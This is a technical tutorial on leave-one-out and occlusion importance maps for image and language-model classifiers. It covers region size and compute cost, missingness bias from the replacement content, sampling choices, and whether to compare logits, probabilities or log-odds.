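An algorithm such as SLIC can divide an image into segments, or "superpixels", by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The user then removes one segment at a time, so 50 segments need only 50 runs of the classifier. A segment can cover a wheel without including the road behind it. But segments differ in area, and a large one may score higher simply because removing it takes away more of the image. Segment outlines also depend on the colours in the image, so the importance map will follow the edges of objects even if the classifier ignores those objects.

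Bansal and colleagues found signs of this in LIME, a method that greys out random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the results. When they changed only the random seed, the similarity of the maps for the two ordinary networks was below 0.6, but a measure that compares the direction of edges stayed high. They attribute the high edge similarity to the superpixels, which impose the same structure on every map. They also scored the maps by restoring the top-ranked pixels to a blank image and tracking the rise in probability. This score varied 130 times as much with the number of superpixels as with the seed. Leave-one-out with segments needs no random seed, but the user still has to choose the number of segments.

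In video, a region also has a duration. A box fixed in one place covers a diver in one frame and empty air in the next, so Uchiyama and colleagues let each mask follow the motion. In a test of whether the highest point of the map lay on the person performing the action, the moving masks scored higher than fixed boxes, with 0.68 against 0.52 for one network and 0.75 against 0.60 for another. The fixed boxes lasted for only half of each clip, so tracking may not account for the whole gain.

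### Counting the runs

For a square image of side $H$, a square patch of side $k$ and a step of $s$, the number of positions is

$$\left(\frac{H - k}{s} + 1\right)^2$$

For a 224-pixel image, a 35-pixel patch and a step of 7, this gives (189/7 + 1)² = 28² = 784 runs, plus one for the original image. If the division leaves a remainder, the user rounds down. A strip along two edges then stays uncovered unless the user adds a border to the image or an extra row of patches.

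| Regions | Runs, plus one for the original |
|---|---|
| 3 by 3 grid | 9 |
| 50 segments | 50 |
| 35-pixel patch, step 35, on 224 by 224 | 36, with 14 pixels uncovered |
| 35-pixel patch, step 7 | 784 |
| 35-pixel patch, step 1 | 36,100 |
| Each colour value of a 32 by 32 image | 3,072 |
| Each colour value of a 224 by 224 image | 150,528 |

Halving the step roughly quadruples the number of runs, while changing the patch size has much less effect. Bansal and colleagues tested five patch sizes with a step of 3, which required a total of 21,940 runs for each image and network.

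Each run returns a score for every class, so one set of runs is enough to make the maps for all classes. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions, whereas for exact Shapley values it doubles with each added region. Uchiyama and colleagues' timings for one video network are consistent with proportional growth, at 0.73 seconds for 196 masks and 2.55 seconds for 784. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer of the network, took 0.02 seconds.

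### Cutting the cost

Batching is the easiest way to save time. The runs do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many covered copies at once. At 64 copies per batch, the 784 copies need 13 batches. Batching does not change the amount of arithmetic or, apart from rounding, the scores.

Coarse-to-fine search reduces the number of runs by starting with large patches and dividing only those with high scores. On a 224-pixel image, a first pass with 56-pixel squares takes 16 runs, and dividing the best four into 14-pixel squares takes another 64. The total is 80, compared with 256 for covering the whole image with 14-pixel squares. However, the first pass can discard regions that matter, because a large square can score near zero when one part of it supports the class and another part counts against it.

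Gradients can replace the separate run for each mask. Uchiyama and colleagues use the straight-line approximation to estimate every mask's score from one run and one backward pass, which reduced the time for 196 masks from 0.73 to 0.30 seconds. In tests that delete and restore pixels, the estimated maps did worse on one collection of videos and slightly better on another. The approximation is still poor where the probability has levelled off. Valois and colleagues use the gradient only to decide where to place the masks, and still run the network for each one.

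A fourth possibility is to train a second model to predict the scores. In Schwab and Karlen's method, CXPlain, the user first removes each region from a set of training images and records how much the classifier's error on the true class grows. The second model learns to predict each region's share of the total, and can then produce a map for a new image without masking. Preparing $N$ training images with $p$ regions each takes $N(p + 1)$ runs of the classifier. With 10,000 images and 256 regions, that is 2.57 million runs, the same number needed to compute the maps of those 10,000 images directly. The method is therefore worthwhile only for someone who has many more images to explain or needs each map quickly.

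Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on 100 photographs of gorillas and zebras. When they masked the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest, CXPlain's choice reduced the classifier's confidence more than LIME's did. They also note that CXPlain's maps concentrate on the gorilla, while LIME and another method mark part of the wall behind it. This is weaker evidence, because a model trained on many maps of gorillas may learn to mark gorillas in general, even in a photograph where the classifier relied on the wall. To show where CXPlain's predictions are uncertain, they train several copies on random resamples of the data and report how widely the copies disagree. On handwritten digits, the copies tended to disagree more when the errors in the ranking were larger.

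### Words and passages

In text, the regions can be words, sentences or whole passages. The trade-off is similar to the one for images. Removing one word from a long document seldom changes the output much, but a whole page may contain several reasons for an answer, which a single score can't separate. Text has natural boundaries, so a user rarely needs sliding windows.

Large language models have made the cost urgent again, because each run is expensive and people often give them long documents to answer from. Such a model works as a classifier at every step: it gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of a complete answer, which serves as the class score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage $s_i$ as

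$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

where $R$ is the answer the model gave, $Q$ the question and $C$ the set of passages. The answer stays fixed, so the model never has to write a new one. It only has to assess the old answer without the passage. With $n$ passages this takes $n + 1$ runs.

Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts:

- **Reusing earlier work.** A language model processes text from left to right, so removing the eighth passage changes nothing in its processing of the first seven. Storing those results saves about half of the arithmetic in theory, and in practice made the computation about 1.6 times as fast. The scores stay the same apart from rounding.
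- **Paragraphs first, then sentences.** This is coarse-to-fine search. With ten paragraphs, the user might keep the two with the highest scores and test only their sentences. On one set of questions, the score of a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so discarding low-scoring paragraphs loses little.
- **A smaller model as a stand-in.** The small model assesses the large model's answer. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from one with 70 billion, and a model with 1 billion still reached 0.88.
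- **Selecting with the small model, scoring with the large one.** When the 8-billion model kept only its ten highest-ranked sentences, these included 85% of the sentences with exceptionally high scores in the large model.

Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast as it is without them, and 30 times as fast as generating the answer. Liu and colleagues tested them on answering questions from documents, where a few passages usually hold the answer. An essay that draws a little from every page would be harder for any method that discards most of the text early.

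Later work has taken several directions. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, remove groups of passages and use each result to decide which group to try next, with up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods. This gives up the strict one-at-a-time comparison. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values with a number of runs that does not grow with the length of the text. They treat each passage as something the user can fade out gradually, and measure how the score responds when many passages fade by random amounts at once. For an error of size $\varepsilon$, the number of runs is proportional to

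$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method restricted to the same kind of query can do better by more than a constant factor. Their guarantee depends on the score responding smoothly as passages fade. So far they have tried the method on a single prompt with twelve short passages, where, as they acknowledge, removing each passage in turn may be faster.

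Like CXPlain, *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to predict leave-one-out scores. It explains classifiers built from language models, which choose among fixed answers instead of writing text. The second model, trained on 44,747 questions, is only a weighted sum of attention values, which govern how much the classifier draws on each part of the text. It adds 2 to 7% to the time of an ordinary run. Leave-one-out itself takes 33 to 36 times as long as an ordinary run, about what one would expect for test documents that average 37 regions.

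The predicted scores also matched the evidence marked by people better than the real leave-one-out scores did on 20 of 24 classifiers. Cheng and colleagues want to find the passages relevant to the question, which they distinguish from finding what influenced the prediction. The closer match therefore doesn't show that the predicted scores explain the classifier better than the real ones. Their method can point to the evidence for the right answer even when the classifier gives a wrong one. That helps a reader check the answer, but someone investigating the error needs to find the passage that misled the classifier.

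A passage can score low because the model already knew what it says, because another passage repeats it, or because it has nothing to do with the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero, converts the others into shares of the total, and treats any passage with less than an equal share as something the model mostly knew already. With scores of 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, only the first passage would count as a source, with a share of 83%.

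### Choosing a size and reporting it

No single size suits every input, so the safest course is to make several maps and report how they differ.

1. Decide which details the map has to separate, such as an eye from an ear or one sentence from the next. The region should be smaller than the distance between them.
2. Make maps with at least three sizes. For a 224-pixel image, patches of 14, 28 and 56 pixels with a step of 7 need 961, 841 and 625 runs, or 2,427 in total plus one for the original.
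3. If the map is blank, try a larger patch. If the marked area widens by about as many pixels as the patch does, the part that matters is probably smaller than the patch, and a smaller one will locate it better.
4. Rely on the features that appear at neighbouring sizes. If a spot shows up at only one size, report it together with that size.
5. Keep the size and step fixed when comparing classifiers, and choose them before looking at the comparison. Otherwise a difference between the maps may come from the patch.
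6. When using a shortcut, compute the exact scores for a small sample and report how well the two agree.
7. State the size of the input, the size of the patch in pixels and as a share of the area, the step, the treatment of the borders and the way of combining overlaps. For segments, name the algorithm and the number of segments, and for text, give the rule for splitting it.

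## Choosing what replaces the removed region

With most image networks, a user can only simulate removal, by writing something else into the region, such as black, grey, blur or newly generated content. The classifier processes that content like any other part of the picture. A leave-one-out score therefore has two components:

$$f_c(x) - f_c(x_{R \to r}) = \underbrace{\big[f_c(x) - f_c(x_{-R})\big]}_{\text{lost evidence}} + \underbrace{\big[f_c(x_{-R}) - f_c(x_{R \to r})\big]}_{\text{reaction to the replacement}}$$

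Here $x_{-R}$ stands for the picture with the region truly absent. The network has no output for such a picture, so the user can measure only the sum of the two components. Masking the top-centre cell of the Doberman photograph lowered the score by 28 percentage points. The loss of the cell's content could account for 25 of them and the black square for 3, or the other way round. The second component can also be negative. For example, a grey square on a photograph of an elephant might raise the score for "elephant" and offset part of the drop caused by removing the content.

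This second component is usually called missingness bias, a name introduced by Jain, Salman and colleagues in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). It is the error caused by the classifier reacting to the replacement as well as to the loss of the region.

### Blacked-out patches and dropped patches

Jain and colleagues compared a ResNet-50, which is convolutional, with a small vision transformer. The transformer divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the user can delete a region's tokens without replacing them. Using 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers blacked out squares for the ResNet and dropped the matching tokens for the transformer.

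When squares of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, the ResNet's answer changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. It changed even when the blacked-out squares were the ones a gradient map ranked lowest. The transformer's answer stayed "flatworm" or changed to "sea slug". With half of every picture blacked out at random, the ResNet's answers were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's remained spread almost evenly over the 1,000 classes. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

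They then tested how this affects explanations by running LIME with eight replacement colours, which were every combination of red, green and blue at zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of squares that LIME ranked highest, dividing the number of squares on both lists by the number on either. Two random lists of 20 squares out of 196 share about two squares, which gives a value near 0.05. The ResNet's explanations agreed little better than random ones, so changing the colour from black to yellow would have largely changed the explanation of the same prediction. Colour doesn't affect the transformer's explanations, because dropping a token requires no replacement colour.

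### When only one patch is hidden

Much of this evidence concerns pictures with many squares missing. Jain and colleagues' example images have 75 of 196 squares removed, or 38% of the area, and LIME also hides many regions at once. Leave-one-out hides only one region at a time, and a single black square doesn't make a picture look like a crossword puzzle the way many do. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that the bias grows strongly with the share of the input removed.

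The bias remains even when only one patch is removed. The most direct measurement comes from Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They slid a grey patch 53 pixels wide, about 5.6% of the picture, over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At positions outside the box that marks the object, where the patch hides only background, it changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average. When a generator filled the same patch with plausible background, the change was 0.04. The difference of 0.05 is a rough estimate of the classifier's reaction to grey. It may be too high, because the generator may also have redrawn background that the classifier was using.

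An effect of 0.09 is small compared with the Doberman's top-centre cell, which scores 0.28, but it matters for weak regions. A patch of wall that scores 0.08 on a grey-square map may have contributed nothing to the prediction.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues removed an intermediate amount of each image, between one patch and many. They blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still listed the same other objects. The ResNet's list changed more often than the transformer's. Part of this difference may reflect real dependence on the people, since a person makes a tie or a skateboard more likely, and the two networks may use that hint to different degrees.

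For a leave-one-out map, the size of the classifier's reaction to the replacement itself matters less than how much that reaction varies across the image. If a grey square lowered the classifier's score by 0.05 everywhere, every region's importance would rise by 0.05 and the ranking would stay the same. In practice the reaction varies, because a grey square adds four sharp edges to a clear sky but little that is new to gravel. A replacement can also match the region it covers. Black squares on the dark border of a brain scan change nothing, so the border scores zero even if the classifier relies on the border being dark.

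### Constant colours, blur and noise

A constant colour is the replacement that takes the least computation and is easiest for someone else to reproduce. The two usual choices are black and the average colour of the training images, which for ImageNet is close to mid-grey. The description in a paper is often only that the region was set to zero, which is ambiguous because most programs subtract the average colour before passing a picture to the network. The region is black if it was set to zero before that step and grey if it was set to zero afterwards.

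Jain and colleagues argue that black is not neutral if the network adds constants inside its layers or if only part of the picture is covered, although users sometimes defend it as neutral because its input value is zero. They repeated their tests with the average colour, one random colour per picture and a random colour for every pixel, and found much the same bias each time. The bias also appeared in three other convolutional designs and with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, though it was weaker for the largest patches.

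Blur keeps the region's colours and removes the detail, so it creates no hard edges. Jain and colleagues found less bias with blur than with a constant colour, but they could still roughly make out what was in a picture after blurring all of it. Classifiers can also get information from a fully blurred picture. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole of each of 2,000 photographs, the network still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. Blurring a region therefore tests whether its fine detail mattered, and if the score doesn't change, the classifier may still be using the region's colour and rough shape.

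Agarwal and Nguyen also compared four replacements on 1,000 photographs of birds. They cut out the bird along its outline, filled the gap and counted how often a standard network still named the correct species.

| Content of the bird's outline | Correct | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| The bird | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Generated background | 8.9% | 0.707 |
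| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

Accuracy falls when evidence disappears, but also when the replacement pushes the network towards some other class, and noise may do both. The table therefore can't show that noise is the best choice, although it would be if low accuracy meant that the replacement removes the evidence well, as they assume. The accuracy for grey has a separate explanation, because a grey patch in the shape of a bird still shows the bird's outline, which a square patch would not.

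### Sampling from the surroundings

Instead of choosing one replacement, the user can average over many. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method of 2008 averages the class probability over the values that the removed feature could have had:

$$p(c \mid x_{-R}) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x_{-R})\; p(c \mid x_{R \to r})$$

This defines the missing output in the first formula of this section. The difficulty is estimating $p(r \mid x_{-R})$, the probability of each possible content given the rest of the picture. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko ignored the rest and used $p(r)$, which amounts to pasting in content from other examples. This is called marginal sampling. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, object that a pixel depends heavily on its neighbours. They sample conditionally, assuming that the nearest pixels matter most and that a pixel's relation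 to its neighbours is the same everywhere in the picture.

1. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to patches 14 pixels wide. It records the average value of each pixel and how each pair of pixels varies together.
2. Choose an inner patch of 10 by 10 pixels to remove, with a 14-pixel patch around it. The 96 pixels of the surrounding ring stay visible.
3. Draw new content for the inner patch, given the ring. If $o$ is the ring and $w$ the inner patch, the normal distribution gives the inner patch an expected content of
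$$\mu_w + \Sigma_{wo}\Sigma_{oo}^{-1}(x_o - \mu_o)$$
where $\mu$ holds the averages and $\Sigma$ the covariances. The draw adds random variation around this.
4. Paste the content in and run the classifier. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are ten results, and average the ten probabilities. More samples made no significant difference.
5. Subtract the result from that of the original picture, after converting both probabilities to log-odds.
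6. Move the inner patch by one pixel and start again from step 2. The map's value at each pixel is the average over all the patches that covered it.

On a 224-pixel image, the patch has 215² = 46,225 positions, and ten samples at each require 462,250 runs. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per picture, depending on the network. Most of that time is due to moving the patch one pixel at a time. With a step of 7 pixels, the same patch has 31² = 961 positions and requires 9,610 runs.

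Zintgraf and colleagues compared conditional sampling with marginal sampling, which replaced each region with patches from the same place in other photographs. The conditional maps concentrated more closely on the object. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal sampling also marked pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbors. Under conditional sampling, a region scores high only if it affects the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. They regard the lower scores of predictable pixels as an improvement because such pixels are redundant, but the classifier may still be using them.

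### Generated content

A normal distribution fitted to small patches produces smooth, blurry content. A generator, here a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, can produce convincing grass or brickwork. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, filled them in six ways and measured the probability of the correct class. They expected a good replacement to keep this probability high, because removing random pixels should not destroy the object. The two trained generators kept it clearly higher than the average colour, blur and random colours did.

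Chang and colleagues use the generator to search for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's prediction, whereas Agarwal and Nguyen use it in ordinary leave-one-out. Their generator fills a sliding patch at each position to match the rest of the picture. Compared with grey fill, the resulting maps varied less with patch size on two of three similarity measures and were slightly better at locating objects, with an error of 39.0% against 41.9%. But drawing a box around the whole picture also gives an error of about 39%, so the result isn't impressive. Their generator took 0.2 seconds to complete a 512-pixel picture, and at that rate the 4,356 positions of their sliding patch would take almost 15 minutes.

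The more serious problem is that a generator can put back what the user took out. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, which shows a freight car, the network gives the label "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch 29 pixels wide lowers this to 0.391. When they used the generator to fill the same patch, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. The grey patch may have exaggerated the importance of that part, or the part may really have been important and the generator redrew it.

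An example shows the size of the second effect. Suppose that a two-class classifier puts the top class ahead by 3 logits and that the whole lead comes from one wheel of a car. The top class has a probability of 0.953 with the wheel and 0.5 without it, so the wheel's true score is 0.453. If a generator that sees the rest of the car draws a new wheel nine times out of ten, the average probability after removal is 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.907. The wheel then scores 0.045, a tenth of its true score.

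Chang and colleagues expect their method to improve as generators do, because completed pictures will look more natural. Better generators do reduce missingness bias, but they are also more likely to restore the missing wheel, which makes the other error worse. That error is greatest for a small patch inside a large object, where the surroundings reveal the content. Removing the whole object at once avoids most of it, because the generator then has only the background to work from.

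Generators can also add evidence to a region that had none. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the birds in their photographs and had the generator fill in the backgrounds, it drew feathers and beaks around the birds. In leave-one-out, a patch of sky next to a bird could then get a negative score because the generator had drawn bird parts in it.

### Dropping tokens and retraining

Dropping tokens avoids all these choices for a vision transformer, but it requires access to the network's internals, and the regions must follow the network's grid. If a region covers only part of a grid square, Jain and colleagues drop the whole square, which removes slightly more than the user intended. Transformers were also less sensitive than the ResNet when the researchers blacked out pixels instead of dropping tokens, so part of the advantage comes from the network's design.

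The advantage may not carry over to other data. Sridhar and colleagues tested a larger transformer on three collections of medical images, using attention masks, which stop the network from drawing on the removed squares. By their measure, masking gave slightly less missingness bias than black squares on two collections and more on the third. Removing words from text also produces an unusual input, a sentence with gaps. When they compared deleting words with replacing them by a placeholder, deletion gave slightly less bias on one set of medical exam questions and more on another.

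The other way to make a network tolerate missing regions is to train it on images with missing regions. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out at random, and its predictions were far more robust when they removed squares afterwards. The transformer trained the same way behaved much like the original transformer. Unlike the retraining in LOCO, this method produces a single network that can handle gaps anywhere.

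Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. The larger drawback is that the new network has different weights and may rely on different regions, so its map does not explain the old network's predictions. Someone who is still building a classifier can avoid this by training with masks from the start and putting that network into use. An auditor who has to explain an existing one cannot. (Researchers also retrain networks to evaluate importance maps, which is a separate use.)

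### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues propose to leave the classifier and the replacement alone and correct the outputs. Their method, MCal, starts from a measure of the bias. They count how often the classifier predicts each class on complete inputs, which gives shares $P_k$, and how often on inputs with parts removed, which gives shares $P'_k$. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

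$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_k P'_k \log \frac{P'_k}{P_k}$$

The divergence is zero if removal leaves the share of scans assigned to each class unchanged. If a classifier labels 50% of complete scans and 80% of masked scans as healthy, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms.

The correction takes the logits $z$ of a masked input and computes new ones:

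$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

With $m$ classes, $W$ is an $m \times m$ table of numbers and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers. For a brain tumour dataset with four classes, that makes 20 numbers. A short optimization chooses them so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the complete input. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and fitting took at most five seconds in one set of tests. The method needs the network's logits but no access to its internals. Because the bias depends on how much is missing, Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each fraction of the input removed.

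The tests used medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data. The uncorrected classifiers received black squares in images, a placeholder word in text and average values in tables. The alternative replacements were the average colour for images, deletion for text and average values for tables. All the figures are divergences, so lower is better.

| Data | Uncorrected | Other replacement | Retrained | Built-in handling of gaps | MCal |
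|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet records | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
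| Heart-rate records | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had a lower divergence than the other replacement on all eight datasets and than retraining on seven. The comparison with retraining gives MCal an advantage, because each of its corrections handled one share of missing input, while a single retrained model had to handle them all. Sridhar and colleagues say that a single correction for all shares usually does worse than retraining. Small differences in the table mean little, since the first two columns for the patient records both describe filling in averages but differ by up to 0.04.

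More seriously, the measure treats every shift in the predicted classes as bias, though some shifts are justified. If the removed squares contained the tumour, "healthy" is a sensible answer for what is left. The tests removed up to 15 of every 16 parts, so this must have happened often. The fitting has the same flaw, because it rewards the correction for restoring the original answer even when the evidence for that answer is gone. The measure also misses errors that cancel out. If masking changed ten predictions from tumour to healthy and ten from healthy to tumour, the divergence would be zero.

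Sridhar and colleagues checked that the corrected brain-scan classifier gives better explanations with LIME and SHAP, two methods that remove many regions at once. They did not test leave-one-out, where the correction would probably help less. In leave-one-out, every masked picture lacks the same share of its area, so the same correction applies to all of them. If the class score is a logit, $b$ adds the same amount to every masked score and cannot change the order of the regions. Only $W$ can change the order, by adjusting the score of one class according to the logits of the others.

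### Whether the replacement should match the rest of the picture

Zintgraf's sampling and the generators are both meant to produce content that fits its surroundings, but researchers disagree about whether this is the right goal. They have mostly debated this for tables of data and Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added, but the question applies to any method that removes features.

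Covert and colleagues argue for respecting the correlations in the data. If the class score is the probability of the class given the whole input, the laws of probability determine its value given only part of the input. That value is the average in Zintgraf's formula, weighted by $p(r \mid x_{-R})$ rather than $p(r)$. No other way of removing features is consistent with those laws. The leave-one-out score then measures the information that the region adds to the rest of the picture. Christopher Frye and colleagues developed the same approach for Shapley values in 2020.

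Janzing and colleagues argue the opposite in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They distinguish observing a value from setting it. A low barometer reading predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. Judea Pearl's do-operator is the standard notation for setting a value. They argue that to find out what a model does with its inputs, one should set the remaining features and sample the removed ones from their usual distribution, regardless of the values of the others, which is called marginal sampling. They warn researchers against "improving" SHAP by bringing back the correlations between removed and remaining features.

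For example, suppose two pixels, A and B, always have the same value, which is 1 in half of all pictures and 0 in the rest. The classifier outputs the value of A and ignores B. In a picture where both are 1, the scores are as follows.

| Method | A (used) | B (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, correlation broken | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, correlation respected | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, correlation broken | 0.5 | 0 |
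| Shapley value, correlation respected | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The case in the last row troubles Janzing and colleagues because B gets half the credit although the classifier never uses it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues that the conditional method treats each of two correlated features as a cause of the other, and calls the method "fundamentally flawed" for such data.

Leave-one-out cannot make this mistake. Changing a pixel that the classifier ignores never changes the output, so B scores zero with any replacement. Its weakness is in the second row, where A also scores zero because the replacement restores its value from B, as the generator restored the wheel. Zero is correct by Covert and colleagues' standard, since removing A loses no information, but it is wrong for someone who wants to know which pixel the classifier uses.

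An importance map is supposed to show what the classifier relied on, which favours breaking the correlations. Doing so causes more problems in photographs than in tables. A mismatched age and weight make a patient record odd, but a square of beach in the middle of a dog adds edges on all four sides and may contain evidence for another class. Averaging over patches from many photographs reduces the effect of this misleading evidence but not of the edges.

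### Repeating the map with three replacements

Every replacement introduces some error, but the errors differ, so a user can make the map three times with replacements that should fail in different ways. Black, grey and white would be a poor choice because all three add a flat square with sharp edges. A better set is the average colour, patches from the same place in other photographs, and generated content. A 35-pixel patch and a step of 7 pixels give 784 positions. The average-colour and generated-content maps each take one run per position, and the borrowed-patch map takes ten if it averages over ten patches. The total is 784 × 12 = 9,408 runs, plus one for the original image.

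Each map also needs a threshold. One way to set it is to find the median score of several areas that should not matter, such as a plain wall far from the object, and count only scores clearly above that median. Using several areas is safer than using one because the classifier may rely on any single area, even the wall. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 for all three maps of a dog photograph, and four regions score as follows.

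| Region | Average colour | Other photographs | Generated content | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 | Keep |
| Ear | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 | Probably used, but the generator redraws it |
| Curtain | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Probably a reaction to the flat square |
| Floor | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | No effect found |

Only the face scores as important under all three replacements, so it is the only region that the user should report as important without qualification. The user should add a separate note about the ear, because it scores as important under both replacements that break the correlation, and should remove the curtain from the map.

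The check sets a high bar for claiming that a region matters, but failing it is only weak evidence that a region is irrelevant. *Null importance* (2026) calls a feature causally irrelevant only if no change from any value to any other alters the outcome. Three replacements are a tiny sample of what a patch could contain, so low scores for the floor do not prove that the classifier ignores it.

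## Choosing which class score to compare

After choosing the regions and the replacement, the user still has to choose which class score to compare. The logit and the probability of the same class can rank the regions in opposite orders.

### Two regions, two rankings

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the logits 8, 2 and 0. Removing region A lowers the first logit to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. Removing region B leaves the first logit at 8 but raises the second to 7, perhaps because B contained a detail that ruled out the second class.

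| | Logits | Probability of the first class | Drop in logit | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 8, 2, 0 | 0.997 | | |
| Without A | 5, 2, 0 | 0.946 | 3 | 0.051 |
| Without B | 8, 7, 0 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.266 |

Judged by the logit, A matters and B does nothing. Judged by the probability, B matters about five times as much as A.

The slope of the softmax explains the difference. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the rate at which the probability $p_c$ changes with the logit $z_i$ of any class:

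$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_i} = p_c(\delta_{ic} - p_i)$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i$ and $c$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. For the full photograph, the slope is 0.0028 for the first class's own logit and −0.0025 for the second class's. A rise in the rival's logit therefore hurts almost as much as an equal fall in the class's own. Removing B cuts the lead over the second class from 6 to 1, while removing A cuts it only to 3, so B costs more probability.

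Both slopes are tiny because the prediction lies on the flat part of the curve near 1. Removing A lowers the first logit by 3 and the probability by 0.051. If that logit then fell by another 3, from 5 to 2, the probability would drop by 0.478, to 0.468.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives an extreme example, a photograph that a ResNet-18 classifies as an axolotl with probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Cai's gradient-based map shows the animal when computed from the logit but not when computed from the probability. Leave-one-out tests larger changes than a gradient does, but it can also fail on this image if it compares probabilities. If removing a patch lowered the axolotl logit by 10 and left the other logits unchanged, the probability would fall by only about $2 \times 10^{-11}$.

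### Why a single logit can mislead

The logit avoids the flat part of the curve, but it can change when the probabilities do not, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose removing a region C lowers all three logits by 3, to 5, −1 and −3. C then has a logit score of 3, the same as A, although removing it changes none of the probabilities.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". Adding the same arbitrary function of the image to all of a network's logits can change its logit maps without changing any prediction. They advise measuring the change in probability or accuracy when pixels are deleted, rather than the change in a logit. Lerma and Lucas add that two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities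 but very different logits, since the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities.

The argument shows what could happen, but not how large the common shift is in ordinary networks. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compared plain logit maps with maps that had the average of the other classes subtracted. The subtraction removes any common shift, yet the two kinds of map looked extremely similar for a network that identifies bird species. This suggests the shift was small there, though they show only four photographs.

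Logit maps also tend to look alike for similar classes. Zintgraf and colleagues made maps of an elephant photograph for the network's top three classes, all of them kinds of elephant. The logit maps were similar because the same features identify every kind. The probability maps differed, and the ears distinguished the chosen kind from the other two.

### Log-odds and the weight of evidence

The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong. Zintgraf and colleagues score a region by the fall in the logarithm of the odds, which they call the weight of evidence:

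$$\mathrm{WE}_c(R) = \log_2 \frac{p_c(x)}{1 - p_c(x)} - \log_2 \frac{p_c(x_{R \to r})}{1 - p_c(x_{R \to r})}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and one bit means that the odds halve. Natural logarithms give the same score in nats, which are 1.44 bits each.

| | Odds of the first class | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 355 to 1 | |
| Without A | 17.7 to 1 | 4.33 bits (3.00 nats) |
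| Without B | 2.7 to 1 | 7.03 bits (4.87 nats) |

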